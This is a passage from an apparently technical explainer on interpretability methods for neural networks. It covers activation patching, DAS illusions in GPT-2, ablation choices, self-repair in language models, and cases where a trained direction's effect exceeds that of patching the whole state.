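| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the predicted answer without changing h3, which still holds 1. The other 4 in the output comes from h2, which is 0 on every natural input. This works for any pair of inputs, so the combined direction has an IIA of 100%, the same as h3.

Measuring how far the patched state lies from the network's natural states would not have exposed the misleading patch. Every natural state has the form (t, 0, t). The patch on h3 leaves the network 2.83 from the nearest such state, while the misleading patch, on the combined direction, leaves it only 2.45 away.

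### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They used sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, which the model should complete with the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already studied how GPT-2 does this. Attention heads move information between tokens. Heads in layers 7 and 8 compute whether the repeated name came first or second and add the result to the residual stream, a running total of every component's output. Heads in layers 9 to 11 then use that result to find and copy the other name.

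Layer 8 also contains an MLP, a block that processes each token separately through a wide hidden layer. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. Its hidden layer has 3,072 neurons but its output has 768 numbers, so the hidden layer has at least 2,304 independent disconnected directions, along which changes do not affect the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this hidden layer and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template not used in training. Each patch came from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make GPT-2 predict the wrong name.

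Their main measure uses logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before it turns them into probabilities. The right name's logit is about 3.3 higher than the wrong name's on average, which makes the right name roughly 27 times as likely. They report how much of this gap a patch removes. At 0% the gap is unchanged, and at 100% it has disappeared. Above 100% the model prefers the wrong name, and a negative number means that the patch made it favour the right name more strongly. (The table caption in the conference version, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), has this the wrong way round.)

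| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The part of it that the output weights ignore | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half the gap, yet replacing the entire hidden layer slightly widened it. Most of the direction's effect disappeared without the part that the output weights ignore. In the residual stream, by contrast, the trained direction still removed 127.5% of the gap when reduced to the part that the name-copying heads read.

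In another test, they trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The reduction was even larger than with the trained weights.

They also studied facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they trained a separate direction. Patching along this direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP hidden layer had almost no effect on the logits.

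This may explain the earlier puzzle of why changing a layer's weights can alter a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, there is a small, permanent change to the weights that has the same effect on the MLP's output at the patched token. Someone who only wants to edit a fact may not mind activating a dormant pathway, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

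### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these patches have the effects described but deny that the effects are illusions. They argue that there is no reason why a network's later layers should use all the variation that inputs produce in its activations. A direction that carries a variable may therefore include a part that the later layers do not use, which they regard as an ordinary fact about the geometry of networks.

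Wu and colleagues show that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction by applying it to h3 in the three-neuron network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only changes along that direction affect the output. h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a part that does not, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patch from 5 into 1 using only the first part, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 counts as an illusion under this test even though it is obviously the correct neuron.

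The result depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace it spans, which means rescaling the part to length 1. The hidden state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h3 passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the rescaling would make the shortfall larger, but it removes the shortfall.

However, the combined direction also passes the rescaled test. With a single output, any direction that has an effect contains the same readable direction, so the test can't be used to distinguish them. Without rescaling, the combined direction does better than h3, keeping 40% of its effect while h3 keeps 20%. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights read up to 768 dimensions, but the example supports Wu and colleagues' view that the test can't define an illusion.

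Their more important argument is that the combined direction may reveal real causal structure. We can describe the first two neurons by their sum and difference, p = (h1 + h2)/√2 and q = (h2 − h1)/√2. The output is then √2·p + √2·q + h3, which on input x comes to

y = x − x + x.

In this description, the network adds two copies of its input and subtracts a third. Patching the combined direction changes the first copy from 1 to 5, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. Patching h3 changes the last copy instead, which gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. One could say that the network copies its input in two ways, and that an experimenter who found only one of them would have missed the other.

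Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in this example. They give another rotation that completely reverses the roles, so that the combined direction carries the input by itself and h3 becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% right, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. When they repeated the experiment, patching the MLP again flipped about 4% of answers, compared with 70% for the residual stream. They add that a large percentage reduction in the gap can be trivial. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the gap has halved but the answer is the same.

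For the facts, each direction only had to produce one answer for one pair. The corresponding algorithm just returns the source's answer, so it is unsurprising that some direction matches it. They argue that because DAS has trained parameters, it should learn from many examples and be tested on different ones. The conference version by Makelov and colleagues, which Geiger co-authored, also says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

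### Is there hidden structure in the MLP?

Wu and colleagues are right that the name task would not have misled an experimenter who relied on IIA. But their example with a probability of 0.505 starts from a tiny gap. Removing 46.7% of a typical gap in GPT-2 would reduce the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that several heads pass on the position of the names, so one component can matter without flipping many answers.

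They also respond to the idea that the MLP contains two signals that cancel out. They accept that this is possible, since researchers have found whole components that work against each other, and they admit that nobody has a definition of the true mechanistic explanation. But they think it is unlikely here for several reasons:

- Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common.
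- By their argument, nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction. It would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the task.
- In the small example, a rotation within one layer makes the combined direction look natural. In GPT-2, a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, though different kinds of component appear to do different jobs.

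The experiment with random weights is the best evidence for their view. If a random MLP in the same place has an equally effective direction, finding one in the trained MLP is little evidence of what that MLP learned. It does show how the rest of the network would respond to a particular change in the MLP's output. That response is real causal structure, as Wu and colleagues say, but it belongs mostly to the later layers.

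A subspace patch can create activations that no input produces, as the state (3, 2, 1) shows, although Wu and colleagues also write that interchange interventions stay, by construction, within the activations that inputs can produce. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether effects larger than that of patching the whole state come from the network or from the training objective. A later section takes up this question.

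### A patch that activates a silent unit

Dormant pathways don't require a trained direction. Grant and colleagues construct an example with mean-difference patching. Four activations feed into three units:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is the sum of the three units, and the network answers A if the score is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so turning a B into an A means adding the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

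| State | Activations | Units 1, 2, 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer from B to A. In case 1, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states, so the network never uses it to recognise a natural A. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced what makes the network recognise an A.

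Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating a pathway that natural states don't use. This holds for case 1 but not for case 2, where unit 3 stays inactive and the change comes from unit 1. A natural A also uses unit 1, and the three units have exactly the same values as in case 1 of class A, so the network is in a natural state from there on. The input to unit 1 is still unusual, because half of the 0.5 needed to reach its threshold comes from h4, which is 0 in both natural A's.

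As further evidence, they note that the change of answer disappears if we first move the patched state to the nearest point on the line between the two natural A's. This does not show that the original effect came from leaving the natural states, because for both patches the nearest point is the average of class A, the only point on that line that the network does not classify as an A. The network gives this average a score of 0 and classifies it as a B, while every other point on the line gets a positive score.

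### A patch that works in one context and fails in another

Grant and colleagues extend the example to show how a patch can seem harmless and still change later behaviour. They add a fourth unit, which is always 0 except that the context adds a number c to it. The network now chooses the largest of three scores:

- A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5·unit 3
- B = 0.25
- C = unit 3 + unit 4 − 1

In patched case 1, unit 3 is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. When c = 0, the network outputs A, as intended, but only because A and B tie at 0.25 and it picks the first option in the list. When c exceeds 0.75, it outputs C.

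According to Grant and colleagues, the context would not naturally lead to C below c = 1. That is where C's score becomes positive on natural states, but it still has to beat the other scores:

| State | A | B | C | Answers C when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | c > 0.75 |
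| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |

The patch therefore causes a false C for any c above 0.75 and up to 1.25, which is twice as wide as the range they give. For a natural A in case 2, the network would not switch to C until c exceeded 1.5. The patched case 2 does not have this problem because its units have the values of a natural A.

If every test uses c = 0, the patch in case 1 looks like a success. Testing it at c = 1 would reveal the problem, since the network would answer C, whereas any natural A or B would still give its usual answer. In a language model, the context might be the rest of the prompt, and nobody can try every prompt. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing patches in different contexts and reporting any departure from natural states that affects the later layers.

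### Do these patches count for or against an algorithm?

Suppose someone claims that the three-neuron network stores its input in one place and copies it from there to the output. IIA supports this claim equally whether that place is h3 or the combined direction. But if every state counts, patching either location refutes the claim about the other. Patching the combined direction gives (3, 2, 1), where h3 holds 1 but the output is 5. Patching h3 gives (1, 0, 5), where the combined direction has the value it would have on input 1, but the output is again 5. Only 2·h2 + h3, which is the output itself, matches the output in every state.

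If a patch must produce a natural state to count, neither patch counts. This standard rules out the misleading success, but it also rules out the patch on h3, which Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

Patching both locations at once is more informative. If both held the same variable, writing the source's value into both should still give 5. Instead, the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 5) and the output is 9. This rules out either location merely repeating the other, but it doesn't show which one the network uses. That requires further evidence, such as which parts are active on natural inputs. Tests on networks with a deliberately planted pathway, covered in a later section, avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the answer in advance.

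The verdict on the mean-difference patches depends on the claim being tested. Case 1 supports the claim that adding this vector makes the network answer A, but only when c is at most 0.75. It does not support a claim about how the network recognises natural A's. A standard limited to natural states would exclude the patch, and one covering all states and contexts would count the false C against the claim. The misleading verdict comes from counting the unnatural state when it gives the right answer, without testing it further.

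In GPT-2's name task, the whole-layer patch and IIA both indicate that the MLP does not store the order of the names, and only the reduction in the gap suggests otherwise. The factual experiment is more worrying because the trained directions did change the answers, so an experimenter who reported the success rate on those same pairs could easily conclude that the layer stores the facts. Testing each direction on other facts, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would expose a direction that only produces one answer. That test alone would not rule out a dormant pathway, because the direction in the name task kept its effect on new names and a new template.

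## When overwriting hides a mechanism that is there

Interventions can also make part of a network look unimportant when it contributes to the output. For example, a network might copy a positive number x into a neuron p, compute b = ReLU(x − p) in a second neuron, and output y = p + b. Without intervention, p equals x, so b is 0 and p supplies the whole output. If we overwrite p with 0, b rises to x and the output stays the same. Overwriting b with 0 changes nothing either, because b was already 0. An experimenter who overwrites one neuron at a time would conclude that neither matters, but overwriting both with 0 reduces the output to 0.

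The backup also distorts interchange interventions. Copying p = 7 from a source run into a base run on 5 gives an output of 7, as expected if p carries the input. But if we copy in p = 3, the backup adds 2 and the output stays at 5, so the patch appears to fail. Over all pairs of different inputs, p would have an IIA of 50%, even though it supplies the entire output when nobody intervenes.

### What to write in place of a removed part

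Ablation means removing a part of a network. The network still needs a value in that place to run, so the experimenter has to write in another one. Zero ablation writes zeros, and mean ablation writes the part's average value over a set of inputs. Resample ablation copies the value from a run on another input, so it is an interchange intervention with a random source. A later section covers causal scrubbing, a test built on resampling. Optimal ablation writes a constant optimised to do as little damage as possible.

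The XNOR network shows how much the choice matters. Suppose we ablate the pair (h1, h2), which records whether the first two inputs differ, and test all 16 binary inputs:

| Ablation | State it creates | Which answers go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0), a natural state that means "same" | All those where the first pair mismatches |
| Mean | (0.25, 0.25), which no input produces | All those where the first pair matches |
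| Resample | (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), all natural | Half the time, on every input |
| Optimal, using squared error | Two activations with a total of about 0.0025, which no binary input produces | All those where the relations agree |

Zero ablation and mean ablation each make a different half of the answers wrong. If an experimenter tested only inputs whose first pair matches, zero ablation would change nothing, and she might conclude that the network ignores that pair. Mean ablation, using the same average as before, would make every answer wrong on these inputs.

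Zero is an ordinary value in this network, but an attention head in a language model rarely outputs exactly zero, so zero ablation there usually creates an unnatural state. Replacing a value with its mean can do the same. For example, if the natural states lie on a circle, their mean can fall at the centre, where there are none. A resampled value comes from a real run but may contradict what the rest of the network has computed about the current input.

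*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts information, so that the network treats the input as if it were a different one or combines signals that never occurred together in training. Optimal ablation replaces a component's value with the constant that keeps the network's outputs closest, on average, to the original outputs. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement does the average of the damage done by its possible values, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

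Li and Janson tested this on the name task in GPT-2 Small. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. They attribute the extra damage from the other three methods to spoofing. If they are right, those methods greatly exaggerate how much most components matter.

Optimal ablation can also make the opposite error. In the network with the backup, setting p to 0 does no damage, so p would also appear unimportant under optimal ablation. The definition also doesn't require the constant to be a natural state, as the value of 0.0025 shows. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, nonetheless includes optimal ablation as a way to search for circuits, which are sets of components that together account for a behaviour. The search starts each constant at the component's mean and adjusts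 it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

### A connection that counts under one ablation and not another

To test a circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues did this with mean ablation for their name-task circuit, and found that the circuit preserved 87% of the gap between the right and wrong names' logits. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes, such as ablating connections instead of whole components, using resampled activations instead of averages, or ablating at every word instead of particular ones. Depending on the version, scores ranged from below 0%, where the circuit favoured the wrong name, to above 100%, where the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

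A score of 87% could be too high or too low, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied a tiny transformer whose workings are known exactly because it was compiled from a program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections runs from the input to an attention head, which uses only the information about position that the connection carries.

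A connection that carries token positions to an attention head carries the same values in every text. If we resample it from another text, the output doesn't change, so the connection seems to play no part. If we replace it with zeros, the head loses the positions and the computation fails. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and penalized three automatic search methods, which relied on resampling, for missing it. When Miller and colleagues had the methods ablate individual connections and scored them against the circuit that resampling defines, all three found that circuit perfectly.

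A test that only swaps in values from other inputs can't detect a mechanism that produces the same value on every input. That mechanism can be left out of a claim about how the network distinguishes one text from another. But if the claim is supposed to list everything the calculation needs, we have to replace the mechanism's value with one that no text produces.

More recent work treats the choice as one of degree as well as kind. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, study neurons that help a language model judge whether a statement is true. They pair each statement with a version that has the opposite answer. If m is the midpoint of a neuron's values on the two versions, and Δ is its value on the other version minus its value on this one, then writing the value v gives a dose of

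λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

The intact network has λ = 1, substituting the value from the other version gives λ = −1, and substituting the midpoint, which favours neither answer, gives λ = 0. If a neuron is at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on its false version, zero ablation gives λ = −2, which pushes the neuron well past its "false" value. If the two values are 2.1 and 1.9 and the dataset mean is 2.2, mean ablation gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal it was supposed to remove. An experimenter who uses a standard ablation therefore sets λ to a different value for each statement without knowing it.

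### Later layers that make up for a loss

The network with p and b showed self-repair, in which later components change to offset the loss of an earlier one. Wang and colleagues came across it in the name task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then studied it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

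They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

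Two effects compensated for ablating an attention layer. A later attention layer sometimes contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the preferred answer's logit lowered it less once an attention layer stopped promoting that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect predicted the size of the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Wang and colleagues had suggested that networks learn to compensate because of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

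In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and tested the models on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. In several model families, later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before a model computes its output, it divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains has more influence on the output. This alone offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as rough.

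Another part came from neurons that had been offsetting the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, but the 0.7 difference looks like repair.

### Is the compensation there before the ablation?

A backup might be inactive until something removes the main component, or it might respond to that component all along. Studies from 2026 support both possibilities.

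*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to GPT-2 Small, where three heads do most of the copying of the right name. Removing all three changes the average gap between the names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as you would expect from the heads' separate effects.

They prove that no score based on a component's behaviour in the intact network, including the effect of ablating it alone, can always distinguish a fully inactive backup from an irrelevant component. In the small network, b would get the same score as a neuron that is always 0. So they ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows when the main heads are missing. A perfect ranking of the eight backups would score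 1 and a random one 0.5. Theirs scored 0.941, while the best ranking based on the intact network scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method wasn't just detecting damage to the network.

Ahmad and colleagues think that nothing switches on. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the true-or-false judgement. The researchers varied the dose on these neurons and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the right answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping straight line between λ = 1 and λ = −1:

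contribution = own + γλ,

where own and γ are constants for each unit (own may differ between true and false statements). For 52 of the 68, γ was negative, so the unit helped more as the main signal weakened. Many of these units pushed against the right answer in the intact model. One Qwen neuron went from −5.7 in the intact model to +8.7 at a large enough dose.

The straight line isn't enough evidence by itself, because b in the small network also rises in a straight line as we lower p, even though it is inactive when the network is intact. The better evidence is that so many units already opposed the answer before any ablation. But Ahmad and colleagues picked units that had an obvious connection to words like "true" and "false", and they studied one task in detail. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so some heads may still be real backups.

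Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers oppose each other in ordinary runs, without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly cancelled the previous layer's. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2. The pattern developed during pretraining. This makes standing opposition more plausible as a source of self-repair, but it can't be the only source, because GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, is one of the two families without the pattern.

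### Does a backup belong to the algorithm?

If a backup is inactive on every natural input, one can argue that the algorithm should leave it out. McGrath and colleagues point out that a model never undergoes this kind of ablation in use. If the claim covers only natural inputs, adding the backup makes the algorithm longer without improving its predictions. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting a model in states it was never trained to handle, as the rescaling of the residual stream seems to be.

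Gong and colleagues argue for including the backup heads, because a circuit that researchers test by ablation should explain what happens under ablation. Without the backups, the circuit for the name task wrongly predicts that removing the three main heads will destroy the behaviour. Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup heads sometimes copy names on more general text, even when nothing has been removed. They are backups only for one kind of sentence, and a claim about a wider range of text would have to include them anyway.

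Whether b counts as part of the mechanism depends largely on which conditions the claim covers. A claim about natural inputs can leave out a part that is inactive on all of them. But if b is left out because it acts only in unnatural states, then ablating p can't show that p is dispensable, because the result of the ablation depended on b.

In a fairer test of p, we hold b at its natural value of 0 while we patch p. Copying in p = 3 then gives the predicted output of 3, and the network produces the pair (3, 0) by itself on an input of 3. Every interchange intervention succeeds under this test. Gong and colleagues did something similar when they removed the main heads and froze the backups at their original outputs, and the gap between the names shrank sharply.

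The units that oppose the answer in the intact model are an easier case. They affect the output on natural inputs, so a full account of the algorithm has to include their effect, whatever we decide about backups.

### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

With a language model, we can rarely check whether an ablation led us to the right conclusion. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, down to its 3,510 transistors, and ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it.

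They then disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, though they describe this as removing it, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. A chip with a transistor stuck on is malfunctioning, even though "on" is an ordinary state for a transistor.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

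(These add up to 3,511, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.)

Each transistor in the chip belongs to some simple general-purpose part, such as a circuit for adding binary digits. When lesioned, 186 transistors each stopped only one game, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor", because we learn little about what a part does from which games need it to start. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the experimenter could make the chip repeat a single operation.

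The 1,565 transistors whose loss stopped nothing are not necessarily spare. A game might need some of them only after its first frame. Others may already have been on whenever they mattered, so forcing them on would have changed nothing, just as zero ablation changes nothing in the XNOR network when the first pair already matches.

### Disturbing a brain within and beyond its natural range

Neuroscientists face the same problem in the brain, where other regions can take over from a damaged one. They also distinguish perturbations that put neurons into a pattern of activity the brain produces by itself from those that force them into a pattern it does not. An electrode that makes many neighbouring neurons fire together may well force them into an unnatural pattern, even if no single neuron fires unusually fast.

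*Neural constraints on learning* (Sadtler et al., 2014) tested how much this boundary matters. A computer translated the activity of neurons in monkeys' motor cortex into the movement of a cursor. The researchers first recorded which combinations of activity normally occurred, then changed the translation so that the monkeys had to produce different activity to reach the same targets. The monkeys readily learned the new translation if it relied on the usual combinations, but were much less able to learn it if it required other combinations.

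The researchers changed the translation and left the neurons alone, so the experiment shows which states a brain can easily reach, not what happens when someone imposes a state from outside. It does suggest that the natural range reflects how the neurons are connected, not just what the animal was doing. If stimulation outside that range disrupts a movement, the stimulated neurons may normally control the movement, or the abnormal pattern may have interfered with other neurons that do.

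## When a trained intervention creates the effect it reports

In the name task, patching a trained direction in GPT-2's residual stream flipped 74.8% of answers, but replacing the entire stream flipped only 54.8%, even though the entire stream contains that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that such extra effects come largely from the training objective, which usually rewards a direction for changing the output as much as possible. If they are right, a large effect from a trained direction is weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses that part of its state.

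### Published cases where a part beats the whole

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction that carries a grammatical feature. In one of their 29 tasks, a model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They patched a single direction from a source sentence into the other sentence and measured how far this moved the log odds (the difference between the two answers' logits) towards the source's answer. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, DAS scored 10.74 on average, compared with 3.66 for a linear probe and 3.17 for the difference between the two classes' average activations.

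CausalGym also reports scores for whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by these baseline scores and got a median ratio of 2.1 to 3.1, depending on model size.

Arora and colleagues already suspected that DAS owed much of its lead to having access to the model's outputs during training. As a control, they replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give", which are unrelated to the sentences. DAS could make the model produce these words too, and once they subtracted the control scores, it fell behind the probe in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. They also found an effect with DAS in a model that had not yet begun training. But a control like this adjusts the score for a whole task and doesn't measure how much of the effect at a particular word and layer the network would produce by itself.

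The published scores also contain an error. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of base and source, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS still beats whole-state patching at all nine model sizes. When they corrected the code and re-ran the 19 tasks on five smaller models, the difference of averages reached 96% to 98% of the whole-state score, while DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

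The other published case is weaker. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, trained a direction for whether a text is positive or negative. Patching it at every position of a layer in Pythia-1.4b scored 109.8%, on a scale where replacing the whole layer scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7%, but with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not outscore the whole layer. The case for a sentiment direction doesn't depend on this score, because Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

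### How the effects of the parts add up

Let Δ be the source's state minus the base's at the patched location. Let w be the gradient of the log odds, which records how quickly they rise as the state moves in each direction. If the later layers respond in a straight line, moving the state by v changes the log odds by w·v. Then:

1. Whole-state patching moves the state by Δ, so its effect is w·Δ.
2. Patching a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is (w·d)(d·Δ).
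3. If d₁, d₂, ..., dₙ are perpendicular directions that together span the whole state, then Δ is the sum of the movements (dᵢ·Δ)dᵢ.
4. Taking the product with w on both sides, w·Δ is the sum of the effects (w·dᵢ)(dᵢ·Δ).

The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part's effect exceeds the whole's exactly when the combined effect of the other parts is negative. This holds only to first order, because real networks are nonlinear.

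We can also work out the largest effect of any single direction. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. Its effect is

|w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ|(cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)).

The effect is largest when φ = θ/2, where the direction lies halfway between w and Δ. Its value there is ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|). Directions outside the plane of w and Δ have smaller effects.

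Suppose the state has two numbers. The base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 3), so Δ = (1, 3). The output depends only on the first number, so w = (1, 0).

| What we patch | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 3) | 1 |
| The direction of w, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of Δ, (0.32, 0.95) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Halfway between them, (0.81, 0.58) | (2.08, 1.50) | 2.08 |
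| Perpendicular to that, (−0.58, 0.81) | (−1.08, 1.50) | −1.08 |

The best direction has an effect of (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08, and the remainder has an effect of about −1.08. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if all pairs of inputs share one gradient direction, the largest effect divided by the whole effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). Here cos θ = 1/√10, so the ratio is also about 2.08.

Source and base differ by 1 in the first number, the only one the output uses. The best direction moves that number by 2.08 because it turns part of the difference in the unused second number into a change in the first, much as the combined direction did in the three-neuron network. The remainder is negative only because it cancels this extra change, so it is not evidence that the network has a second mechanism opposing the first.

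An effect above 1 also conflicts with what DAS assumes. Grant and colleagues describe DAS as dividing a state into a subspace for each variable and a leftover part that should lie in the behavioural null-space, where changes don't affect the output. If base and source differ only in the variable under test, patching that variable's subspace should then have the same effect as patching the whole state. When the learned subspace has an effect of 2.08 instead of 1, the leftover part has an effect of −1.08, so it isn't in the null-space.

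### What the training objective rewards

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, the loss for each pair is −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the source's answer. This loss keeps falling until p reaches 1. If the unpatched model gives the source's answer a probability of 0.6 when it reads the source sentence, a direction that raises this to 0.9 has a lower loss than one that reproduces 0.6.

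To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective. One alternative minimised the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect, which is the change in log odds when the whole input is replaced. Another, called CDAS, matched the patched model's probabilities for all possible next words to those of the source run.

They used 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and names, and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output. The comparison is cleanest there because nothing else in the run feeds into the answer after that point, so patching the whole state has exactly the total effect.

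In 1,124 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, some single direction had a larger effect than the whole state. DAS with cross-entropy produced a larger effect than the whole state in 1,096 of these. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. Training with squared error from the same starting directions produced effects that differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%, and CDAS produced effects 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect.

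The geometry predicted the size of the excess well. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of state was 79.7 degrees. By the formula above, a direction could then have about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state. For each model, the median error of such predictions was between 2.1% and 5.6%. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits and so departs from the straight-line approximation.)

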